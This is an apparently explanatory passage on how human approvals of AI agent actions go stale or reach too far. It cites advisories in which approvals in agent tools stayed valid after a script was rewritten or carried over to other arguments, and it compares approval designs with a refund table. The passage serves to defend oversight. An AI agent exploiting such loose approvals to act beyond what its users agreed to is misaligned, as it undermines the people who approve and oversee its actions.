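It matters that an approval is narrow, even when nobody withdraws it. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories about security flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, one user's approval of the command `sh ./script.sh` still counted after someone had rewritten the script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval covered more than the user had agreed to, such as the same program with different arguments.

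Tying the approval to a name is therefore too loose. Grigorev approved a `terraform destroy` command that named no target, and it deleted his production database.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that under European payment rules, the code a customer enters for an online payment is valid only for the amount and recipient on the screen, and changing either one cancels it. Many agent toolkits don't yet tie approvals to exact content in this way by default.

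Approved content can stay exactly the same while its effect changes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) reports that in 296 of 542 commits, the approved item stayed the same while files it depends on changed. The approved 80-pound refund has the same problem, because its amount and recipient stay the same when the limit falls.

The table compares four ways to tie the manager's approval. It assumes that the shop keeps the limit in a separate system, and that a write with conditions checks them there too:

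| The approval covers | The agent's request changes to 95 pounds | The customer's name changes | The limit falls to 50 | A colleague pays the refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund this customer" | Pays 95 | Pays | Pays | Pays again |
| 80 pounds to this customer's card | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays again |
| The same, if the order's version is unchanged | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| The same, if the conditions for the refund still hold | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

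An approval should therefore specify the exact action and the conditions under which it holds, and be valid for only one use. EffectMatch, a system described in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), ties each approval to the exact content, the current state, an expiry time and a single use.

The conditions need to include the manager's reasons as well as the agent's. A manager may approve the refund because the request mentions that the customer has ordered from the shop for ten years. If that history turns out to belong to another customer, all five conditions still hold. A safer default is to treat every fact in the approval request as a condition, except those the developer has marked as cosmetic.

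This leads to more repeat requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often tires people and leads them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, while asking too rarely leaves outdated permissions in force. A repeat request is easier to answer if it states what has changed: "The customer has withdrawn the defect report. Refund 80 pounds anyway?"

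An expiry time limits how long an approval can do harm after a change in a fact that nobody thought to make a condition. It can't replace these checks, because the defect report may be withdrawn a minute after the approval, or still be valid a week later.
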